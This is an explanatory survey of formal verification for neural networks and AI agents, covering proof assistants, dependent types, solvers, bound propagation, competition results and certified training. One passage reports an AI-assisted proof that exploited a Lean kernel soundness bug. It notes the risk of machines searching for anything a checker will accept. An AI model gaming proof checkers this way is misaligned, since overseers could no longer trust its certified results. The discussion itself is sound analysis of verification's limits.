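# Formal verification of neural networks and AI agents with dependent types and symbolic methods: what can be proved and what cannot

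## What it means to prove something about a learned system

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, with a machine checking the proof. Engineers developed it for systems that people design in detail, such as processors, compilers and cryptographic code. Neural networks fit that tradition less easily because training sets the parameters that determine their behaviour. AI agents fit it less easily still because they act in surroundings that nobody designed. Even so, a trained network carries out a precise sequence of arithmetic steps, which makes it open to formal methods in principle, as Bollig (2026) observes in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes that is a good recent introduction to the theory. People still disagree on how much can be proved in practice, about which systems, and what such a proof is worth once the system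 is running.

### Tests and proofs

A test runs a system on some inputs and compares the outputs with what the tester wanted. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including sets with infinitely many members. Two small networks from Bollig's notes show the difference. Both have two inputs, three intermediate values and one output. One of them computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂),

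where ReLU is the function that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. For the inputs 3 and 2 the output is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3, and for 4 and 9 it is 0 + 9 − 0 = 9, so the network seems to return the larger of its two inputs. The proof that it always does so takes a few lines. If x₂ is positive, the last two terms come to x₂ − 0; if it is not, they come to 0 − (−x₂), which is x₂ again. The first term equals x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is the larger input, and 0 otherwise. The total is therefore x₁ in the one case and x₂ in the other, and every pair of real numbers falls under one of the two.

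The other network has the same layout but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, with no recognisable pattern. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so a tester who tolerated an error of 0.05 would pass it on both. For 4 and 93 it returns 92.79, which is outside the tolerance. For −5 and −5 it returns 0.07, although the larger input is −5. A tester who tried only small positive numbers would have approved a network that fails badly on negative ones. Trained networks look like this one, but with thousands or billions of weights.

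### Networks and agents as mathematical objects

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers x, applies the affine map Ax + b, where A is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants, and then applies a simple function f, often ReLU, to give f(Ax + b). The network is the composition of its layers, with each layer's output becoming the next layer's input. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the network is a single fixed function, so we can reason about it mathematically like any other function. A large language model has other kinds of layers as well, but with its weights frozen it is also a fixed function, from text to probabilities for what comes next.

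A proof also needs a formal specification, which is the desired property written as a mathematical formula. No one knows how to write a formula requiring an image classifier to label dogs as dogs, because it would have to define which arrays of pixels show a dog. Bollig remarks that anyone who could define this would probably not need the network. Other properties can be written as formulas. Robustness requires that for every image x in a given set, and every image x′ whose distance from x is at most ε, the network N picks the same class for both. That is, argmax N(x) = argmax N(x′), where argmax gives the position of the highest score. Fairness in lending has a similar form, where x and x′ are two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender. One can also formalize the claim that a small network gives the same classifications as a large one on a stated set of inputs, which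 would let an engineer safely substitute the small one.

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly. In each round, the program passes the model a record of the task so far, the model's output names an action, and the program carries out that action through a tool, such as a web search, a shell command, a payment or a motor. The result goes into the agent's memory and becomes part of the next input. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the tools' code, the contents of its memory and how its surroundings respond, as well as on the network's weights. Specifications for such systems have to describe sequences of events. Bollig's example is a requirement that whenever some quantity reaches a critical threshold, it falls back below the threshold soon afterwards.

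### Proof assistants and their kernels

Anyone can check the proof about the larger of two numbers by hand, but long proofs can be too difficult for referees to check fully. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres with hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computation. After years of review, the referees could not certify the whole proof, and Hales set out to have a computer check it.

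The tools for this are proof assistants such as Lean, Agda, Rocq and Isabelle. People or machines write proofs in these programs, which then check them. According to Lean's reference manual, large and complicated pieces of automation, which users call tactics, search for proofs and fill in steps. A small component called the kernel then checks the finished proofs and does nothing else. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the result without relying on how it was produced.

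So the author of a proof need not be trustworthy, or human. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to read. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

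The kernel checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement it is attached to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* stresses that what the statement means is a separate question. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, released in September 2026 with a Lean version, shows why this distinction matters. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean text does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, but checking that code does not support the paper's argument, which is different.

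### Dependent types

Lean, Agda and Rocq are based on dependent type theory. In most programming languages, every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of names", and the compiler rejects a program that uses a list where a number is required. A dependent type depends on a value, as in "list of names of length 5", so checking types can establish facts about values before the program runs.

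For example, the type of a matrix can include its numbers of rows and columns, and multiplication can be defined to accept two matrices only if the left one has as many columns as the right one has rows. In the network that returns the larger input, the first weight matrix has 3 rows and 2 columns, and the second has 1 row and 3 columns. Multiplying the second by the first is well typed, since 3 equals 3. The type checker rejects the opposite order, which would require 2 to equal 1. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a framework for writing and verifying networks in Lean, applies this check to every array of numbers in a network, so the type checker rejects layers that do not fit together. Mismatched shapes are among the most common bugs in deep learning, and the usual frameworks detect them only when the program runs, if at all.

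A proposition can also be a type, whose members are its proofs. Notes on Lean's *First-order logic* describes proving a proposition as "constructing an expression whose type is that proposition". A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A false proposition is a type with no members. This is called the Curry–Howard correspondence, and it explains how a kernel can be small, since checking a proof is a case of checking a type.

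Data and proofs can also sit side by side in one value. The following Lean definition is a version of ReLU for whole numbers that returns its result together with a proof that the result is not negative:

```lean
def relu (x : Int) : { y : Int // 0 ≤ y } :=
  ⟨max x 0, Int.le_max_right x 0⟩
```

The first line states that relu takes an integer x and returns an integer y together with a proof that 0 is at most y. The second line supplies this pair, with the larger of x and 0 on the left and the proof on the right. The proof applies a theorem from Lean's library to x and 0; the theorem states that the second of any two integers is at most the larger of them. If a programmer wrote x in place of max x 0, Lean would reject the definition, because the type would then require a proof that 0 is at most x, and the proof supplied is about max x 0. Code that calls relu can rely on a non-negative result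 without testing for it.

Writing proofs this way is impractical for all but small networks. In their work on *Vehicle*, a specification language for programs that contain networks, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues report that the largest network anyone had verified purely inside an interactive proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, while specialised automatic provers could handle up to millions.

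### Solvers, and how far to trust their answers

Many automatic provers build on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. To verify a network, an engineer writes it as constraints, with each ReLU as a choice between two cases, and adds the negation of the specification. For Bollig's second network, the added constraint would be that the output differs from the larger input by more than 0.05. If the constraints cannot all hold, the property holds for every input. If they can, the solver returns values that satisfy them, including an input on which the network fails.

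Bound propagation takes less computation. It works layer by layer to compute limits that the network's values cannot exceed for any input in a given set. For systems that run over time, model checkers explore every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach and search for a sequence of steps that violates the specification.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every claim with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always returns "unknown" is sound. The interesting tools give up some completeness for speed. For example, suppose both inputs of the first network are between 0 and 1. The simplest form of bound propagation finds that ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂) can each reach 1, and concludes that the output is at most 2. That bound is correct, but the output never exceeds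 1. The method cannot prove this tighter bound because it ignores the fact that the two terms never reach their maximums together. A claim that a verifier fails to prove may therefore still be true. Bollig proves that a decision procedure exists for ReLU networks and properties written in linear arithmetic, so completeness is possible in principle for them, but this does not guarantee that the procedure is fast.

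A sound method can still have a faulty implementation, so verification researchers speak of the trusted base, which is everything one must believe without proof for a theorem to apply to the real system. A network verifier is a large program, and if its answers are accepted unchecked, the whole program is part of the trusted base. One remedy is for the verifier to output a certificate, which is data that a much simpler program can use to confirm the answer. George and colleagues check such certificates in Lean, so the outside tool that produced them need not be trusted.

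The Lean Language Reference lists the assumptions that remain even under the strictest procedure it recommends, in which several checkers examine a proof isolated from the code that produced it. Lean's logic must be sound, the surrounding tools must work, the checkers must not all share a bug, and the theorem must mean what it appears to mean. In July 2026 an error in Lean's kernel came to light. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The post-mortem quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces the acceptance to the way the kernel treated one class of type definitions, and records that the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the formal report. According to the release notes, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), an attacker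 could exploit the bug even under the recommended procedure. An independent checker did not have this bug but had a different one, since fixed, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both.

The episode gives little reason to doubt ordinary proofs, because the exploit needed code that manipulates the kernel in a way they would not. It matters more when a machine searches hard for anything the checker will accept. The manual already groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with proofs written to deceive.

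### From intention to world

For a machine to do what people want, each of five things has to match the next: an intention, a formal specification, a mathematical model of the system, a running program, and the physical world. A worked example from Daggitt and colleagues has all five. A car drives along a straight road of width 6 in a changing cross-wind. A noisy sensor measures its position, and a small neural network steers using the last two readings. The theorem is that if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time, and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road.

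The proof links the specification to the model by showing that, within the model, no sequence of gusts and sensor errors inside those limits takes the car off the road. The other links need other kinds of evidence. A passenger wants to arrive unhurt, and staying on the road is only part of that, so people who know about driving have to judge whether the formula captures enough of that wish. The model moves in discrete time steps and treats the network as an exact function, whereas the car would run compiled code with rounded arithmetic on a particular chip. George and colleagues warn that a property can hold of one object while the deployed system executes another, and engineers guard against this by testing the final program and by verifying compilers and export tools. The limits of 1 and 0.25 are claims about weather and hardware, supported by wind records and sensor calibration. A gust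 that shifts the wind by 1.5 would not contradict the theorem, because it exceeds the limit the theorem assumes.

Engineers can enlarge the model, for example by including rounding errors or the compiler, so that the proof covers more of the chain. Researchers disagree about where to spend that effort, and hold five main views. The first is to prove properties of the trained network itself, using solvers and bounds that work directly on its weights. The second is that the network, specification and proof belong in one typed language, so that nothing gets lost in translation between tools. The third is to leave the network unproved and place it inside a proved system that checks each action before it takes effect. The fourth, a programme called guaranteed safe AI, aims for a checkable guarantee about an AI's effects relative to a mathematical model of the world. Critics of that programme hold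 the fifth view, that proof is useful for components but cannot be the main basis for AI safety.

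## The view that the trained network itself should be proved

People who build network verifiers start from the fact that a trained network is a fixed function f. For any set X of inputs and any condition ψ on the outputs, the statement

∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x))

is then either true or false, however the weights came about. Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, who with colleagues published the solver Reluplex in 2017, built their work on this point. So did Huan Zhang and Zico Kolter, who helped to develop the verifier α,β-CROWN, and Stanley Bak and Taylor Johnson, who write verifiers and help to run the yearly competition between them. In practice, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, a verifier proves the property by showing that no x in X makes ψ(f(x)) false.

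Most verification work concerns local robustness. Take an input x₀ that the network correctly puts in class c, and a small distance ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

∀x, ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j,

where f_c(x) is the score for class c and ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value. For a photograph, this means that nobody can change the answer by making pixels lighter or darker by at most ε each. To prove it, a verifier needs a positive lower bound on every margin f_c(x) − f_j(x) over the whole region. Whether people should want this property in the first place is a separate dispute.

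### A worked example

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show the main methods:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the two ReLUs are the scores of two classes. Then y is the margin between them, and y ≥ 0 means that changing the coordinates of (½, ½) by up to ½ each cannot make the second class score higher than the first. This is easy to see here because x₂ is not negative, so x₁ + x₂ is at least as large as x₁ − x₂, and ReLU preserves that order. Trained networks have no such shortcut, so a verifier needs a general method.

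Reluplex, an SMT solver built for networks, looks for a contradiction between the network's constraints and the negated property, y < 0. Each of the two ReLUs has two cases, which gives four combinations, and the limits on the inputs rule out the two in which x₁ + x₂ is negative. In each remaining combination, all the constraints are linear, and the solver finds that they contradict y < 0. With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any solver to go through. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to postpone choosing a ReLU's case until the solver cannot progress without that choice.

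Interval bound propagation avoids choices altogether. For a layer Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u, the outputs lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs the ranges are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1, so y is at least 0 − 1 = −1. That bound is true but useless, because the first term is lowest at x₁ = 0 and the second is highest at x₁ = 1. In deeper networks such errors multiply. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin substituted intervals for a better method inside three parts of a six-layer digit classifier, the limits on its outputs moved by as much as 792.

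The better method was CROWN, which keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. It encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For z = x₁ − x₂, which runs from −1 to 1, it is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The other ReLU needs no lines, because its input is never negative. Substituting gives

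y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + 3x₂ − 1)/2 ≥ −½.

The bound is better because x₁ appears in both terms and partly cancels. In a network with many layers, CROWN repeats this substitution from the output back to the inputs. A refinement called α-CROWN tightens the result by adjusting the slopes λ with gradient ascent. It cannot help here because the calculation uses only the upper line, and no line below that one stays above the ReLU over the whole range.

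Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by combining bounds with case splits. In the example, one split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ is enough. Where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the second ReLU returns its input, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Where x₁ − x₂ < 0, the second ReLU returns 0, so y = x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative, so y ≥ 0 on the whole square.

How much we can prove depends on what we split. If we cut the square into smaller squares of side h and use intervals on each, the lowest bound is −h. With a uniform grid of 10,000 squares, we could prove only y ≥ −0.01, and we could not prove y ≥ 0 with any finite grid, because y equals 0 along the edge where x₂ = 0. Splitting the inputs works best when there are few of them and the property holds with some margin.

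In larger networks, the verifier computes new bounds for each case and splits any case whose bounds are still too weak. Once it has fixed the sign of every ReLU in a case, the network is linear there, and linear programming gives an exact answer. The search therefore ends eventually, but the number of cases can double with every split. Because the problem is NP-complete, probably no method can always avoid this growth. β-CROWN adds the condition from each split to the bounds using Lagrange multipliers, so it does not have to solve a separate linear program for each case. Graphics processors (GPUs) can then bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass.

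### ACAS Xu, the founding case

Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the lowest of its five outputs determines the advice. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write down requirements that matter to a pilot. For example, one of the ten original properties requires that the network never choose "clear of conflict" in a range of situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

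The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports current results on 186 queries, which come from four properties that apply to all 45 networks and six that apply to one network each. With a limit of 116 seconds per query, three tools settled all of them, and α,β-CROWN finished many in about two seconds. The tools proved that the property holds in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total. Establishing that proportion with certainty required a method that can prove properties as well as find counterexamples.

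### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, either "proved" or a counterexample, and loses 150 points for a wrong one. It earns nothing for a timeout or "unknown". The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost and rescale the points so that each benchmark, a set of related instances, counts equally. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the teams vote for.

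All tools read the same file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) define the current version of the latter in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. After a line giving the version, the query for the worked example looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float64 [2])
  (declare-output Y float64 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
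(assert (< Y[0] 0.0))
```

The assertions describe a counterexample, so the answer "unsatisfiable" amounts to a proof that y ≥ 0. The word float64 specifies the number type. Version 1.0 had no way to specify it, although many solvers reason about exact real numbers while the running network rounds. A query in version 1.0 also could not mention the same network twice, which a claim of monotonicity requires because it compares the outputs for two inputs. In 2026 the organisers included 50 monotonicity queries about the ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one.

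In 2025, seven tools completed the competition, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists α,β-CROWN as the winner, followed by NeuralSAT from George Mason University and PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again with 3,164 correct answers (93.8%), of which 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for it on seven benchmarks of very different sizes.

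| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Not correctly settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, sentence filters | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, turn advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
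| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 images | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

An instance's difficulty does not depend only on the size of the network. For the small vision transformers, which contain products and exponentials as well as ReLUs, 77 of 200 instances remained unsolved after 100 seconds each, while none remained unsolved for the far larger VGG-16, with an average limit of 20 minutes. The overall figure of 93.8% also depends on which benchmarks people submitted. For CIFAR-100, the proposers made the benchmark harder by removing the images that plain CROWN could already verify. But tool builders have little reason to vote for benchmarks on which their tools would fail.

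SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without splitting the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Simple methods therefore find most of the counterexamples, but most of the proofs need branch and bound or something equally elaborate.

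The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 instances, and the organisers found no errors in its answers. Bak and Doug Wehbe produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Writing a competitive verifier evidently takes much less work than it used to.

### Wrong answers and unchecked proofs

Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers because of a bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN 1. On the safeNLP benchmark, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 incorrect ones, but the penalties for the incorrect ones brought its total to −3,270 points and its score to 0.

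The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply one. Since 2026, the counterexample's input must satisfy the stated limits exactly. If the network's output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof.

The competition does not check the proofs themselves. A tool loses points for an incorrect "proved" only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 instances, and the next best tool reported 123. ACT may have a better method, or it may be wrong on some of the other 77. The results don't show which, because the benchmark's proposers had already removed nearly all instances with findable counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark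 may not expose unsound tools.

The problem is clearer with SobolBox, which samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports "unsatisfiable" if none of them breaks the property. Its author describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the organisers credited it with 204 of them. An instance counted as "proved" is therefore one whose answer nobody refuted.

The top tools have better support than that, since their methods are sound on paper and some benchmarks test their code. One benchmark encodes 100 logical formulas whose answers the designer knows, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a tool from the University of Kent, got all 100 right. Another contains counterexamples placed where gradient searches tend to miss them. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these and made its only error on that benchmark. Still, passing such tests is only evidence that a program is correct,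 and verification was meant to give more assurance than testing. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for solvers to output proofs that others can check, which would use the certificates that proof assistants can already verify.

### The largest networks, and language models

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is the largest network in the 2026 competition and the largest for which the competition's tools proved a property of practical interest. It has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, which rule out misclassification when someone alters the image slightly. The alterations range from a change to one pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values. The benchmark dates from 2022, and the tools have become better at it since then, but the competition has not moved on to a larger network.

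Memory is part of the limit, because a verifier has to store much more than the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, whose weights take up about 4 gigabytes. Running CROWN on 2,048 inputs at once took nearly 27 gigabytes, more than the 24 on the GPU that most competitors used. Spreading the weights over two GPUs reduces peak memory by about a third on wide networks without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, though, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights, and splitting the weights does not reduce the memory used by the slopes.

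Language models can be far larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. GPT-2 small, from 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16, but comparable proofs are out of reach even for it because of how its layers work. An attention head scores each token (a piece of text) against itself and every earlier token, turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. It computes each score by multiplying a query from one token by a key from the token it is scored against, and both can change when the input changes.

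*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that exact bounds are hard to compute because of this product, not because of the softmax, the function that produces the weights. An algorithm can find the worst case efficiently if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard, even with only two tokens, if the query varies within a box. Ataei's method gives bounds whose error shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size. These bounds were tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN on every attention head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

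These results concern one head at a time, measured in one direction, but the model has 144 heads in 12 layers, with other components between them. Looseness in one layer's bounds carries into the next. It also makes failures hard to interpret. If a verifier cannot certify a head, the head may be fragile or the bound may just be too weak.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and bounds the next-token choice of the whole of GPT-2 under small perturbations, but its bounds rely on a safety multiplier as well as proof. With a multiplier of 1.5, sampled inputs contradicted some of the bounds. Raising it to 2.0 removed the contradictions in all 450 cases tested, but reduced the certified share at one perturbation size from 54% to 40%. A multiplier tuned on samples may be useful to an engineer, but it does not guarantee that the bounds hold for every input in the region.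 Even a full proof would establish only that one prompt keeps its next token under tiny changes to its numerical encoding, and would not establish what the model will do in conversation.

### Training networks so that proofs succeed

Networks can be trained to be easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each example, whereas certified training adjusts them to reduce an upper bound on the error anywhere within ε of the example. For networks trained this way, bounds that take little compute are fairly tight, so proofs succeed more often. MTL-IBP, a recent version, combines the worst-case error computed from interval bounds with the error on inputs found by an attack. Training on interval bounds alone reduces accuracy more because it restricts the weights so heavily.

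Training a network so that its robustness can be proved still makes it a much worse classifier, and still leaves many of its correct answers without a guarantee. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six networks with MTL-IBP for the 2026 benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues publish the results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best ordinary classifiers exceed 95% accuracy. Kaulen's network classified 83.54% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.04% that the answer stays right when every colour value shifts by up to 2 steps out of 255. For shifts of up to 8 steps, which are still hard for a person to notice, the figures fall to 57.19% and 35.49%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, they were 41.21% and 27.81% for a shift of a single step.

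Some of that shortfall may come from the verifier. Kaulen allowed 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of 60,000 attempts ran out of time. The worst case was a wider CIFAR-10 network, which had higher accuracy (85.37%) than the one above but a lower proved share (60.28%). α,β-CROWN reached no verdict in time for another 14.33% of the test images. The wider network's true robustness could therefore be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, compared with 66.04% to 72.62% for the narrower one, so either could be more robust. Kaulen concludes that progress in certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation. In a sample of 60 cases from these networks, weighted towards hard ones, the competition's best tool settled 38.

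### Small properties of small networks

Critics object that this work proves only small properties of small networks, while the systems that worry people are huge and have no agreed specification. The builders of verifiers can answer that many safety-critical networks are small. The 2026 benchmarks include controllers for aircraft taxiing and quadrotor flight, predictors of how long an aircraft component will last, and networks that propose settings for an electricity grid. Collins Aerospace, which contributed the component predictors, points out that aviation authorities demand strong evidence, including correctness and robustness checks, before they approve a machine-learned function. The tools settled all 62 instances in the Collins benchmark.

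Some of the properties concern control rather than images. For the quadrotor, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 conditions about whether the controller returns the craft to a stable state, and refuted 12. In the cersyve benchmark, the property to prove is that a safety condition, once true, stays true from every state in a bounded space. This is much closer to what an engineer wants than robustness around a handful of test images. The objection is now much weaker for networks of this kind. The remaining weakness is in the description of the surroundings, since in the quadrotor benchmark, for example, a second small network stands in for the physics.

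For language models, the reply is weaker. Marco Casadio and colleagues suggest that a small verified network could screen what reaches a large unverified one. Their benchmark, safeNLP, has two such filters, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and the other for medical queries. Sentence-BERT, a larger language model, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The verifier then has to prove that the filter flags every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. Only 418 of the 1,080 boxes passed, although Casadio and colleagues had trained the filters to resist such changes. Some of the failures may lie at points that no sentence produces. The successful proofs may not cover a new paraphrase either, because nobody has proved that Sentence-BERT would place it inside the box.

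## The view that network and proof belong in one typed language

No proof connects the boxes of numbers verified for the safeNLP filters to the sentences that people care about, and faster solvers would not provide one. Daggitt and colleagues, who develop Vehicle, see such missing connections as a central obstacle to verifying any program that contains a network. George and colleagues, who develop TorchLean, are concerned about a related gap between the network that engineers run and the copy they give to a verifier. Both groups want to describe the network and its specification in a typed language tied to a proof assistant, so that a proof about the network can become a step in a proof about the whole system.

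Earlier researchers tried to do everything inside the proof assistant. In 2017 Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill built Certigrad, a machine-learning system written in Lean, and proved that its training algorithm computes gradients that are correct on average. Their theorem covers the training code but not the behavior of any trained network. In 2023 Achim Brucker and Amy Stell published tools that import trained networks into Isabelle, where users can prove properties of them. This approach works only for networks of up to a few hundred neurons, and Daggitt and colleagues give two reasons. First, people usually prove properties of a program by reasoning about its parts, but the parts of a network have no separate meaning that anyone could state. Second, millions of weights are hard even to represent in a proof assistant, and harder to reason about.

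### The embedding gap

Vehicle therefore leaves the network outside the proof assistant and brings in only a statement about it. The right statement is hard to find because a program usually works with quantities that people understand, such as metres or an applicant's income, whereas a network takes and returns lists of rescaled numbers. So the program needs a function e, called an embedding, that converts its quantities into the network's inputs, and a function u that converts the network's outputs back. If s is the rest of the program and f is the network, the complete system is s(u ∘ f ∘ e), where u ∘ f ∘ e means applying e, then f, then u.

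Suppose we want to prove a property Ψ of the complete system. Daggitt and colleagues split the task using two further properties, Φ and Ξ:

∀h. Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h))

∀g. Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)

Ξ(f)

Here Φ is what the program needs from its learned component, stated in terms of the problem, and Ξ is the matching condition on the network's raw inputs and outputs. Proof assistants are well suited to proving that Φ is enough for Ψ, since that involves only ordinary code, and network verifiers are well suited to proving Ξ(f). But neither tool is suited to proving that Ξ implies Φ. Network verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary code in e and u, and in a proof assistant someone would have to write out Ξ by hand, perhaps over tens of thousands of inputs with no physical meaning. The embedding gap is this lack of a practical way to get from Ξ to Φ.

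Engineers usually write the property three times: as a training objective, as a query for the verifier, and as an assumption in the proof assistant. Nobody proves that the three versions agree. In Vehicle, they write the property Φ, the embedding function e and the unembedding function u once, and a compiler produces all three versions.

### One specification, three uses

The car in the cross-wind shows how this works. In each time step, its sideways position changes by its velocity plus the wind speed. The controller c then adds its output to the velocity. It receives the current sensor reading x₀ and the previous one x₁, both in metres from the centre of the road. The specification Φ is:

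if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, then |c(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

A short calculation shows where these numbers come from. The specification allows any output of the form x₁ − 2x₀ + d, as long as d is smaller than 1.25 in size. If we substitute this into the equations of motion, the old position and velocity cancel, leaving

next position = change in wind − 2 × current sensor error + previous sensor error + d.

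The wind changes by at most 1 and each sensor error is at most 0.25, so the next position is less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 metres from the centre, which is half the width of the road. The sensor reading there is at most 3.25, so the specification applies again at the next step. Daggitt and colleagues prove the safety theorem in Agda by induction over the sequence of gusts and errors, so it covers drives of any length. The proof works for any controller that satisfies Φ, whether or not it is a network.

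The network does not see metres. The embedding turns a reading x into z = (x + 4)/8, so that readings from −4 to 4 become numbers from 0 to 1. To produce Ξ, the compiler replaces each x by 8z − 4. The limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the two ways of breaking the specification become two queries about the network's output y:

16z₀ − 8z₁ + y ≤ 2.75 and 16z₀ − 8z₁ + y ≥ 5.25.

Vehicle passes these to Marabou, a verifier developed from Reluplex. If Marabou finds no solution to either query, the network satisfies Φ. If it finds one, Vehicle converts the solution back into metres, giving the engineer a pair of sensor readings at which the controller fails. Someone who knows about cars can check the original specification without having to read converted values such as 0.09375.

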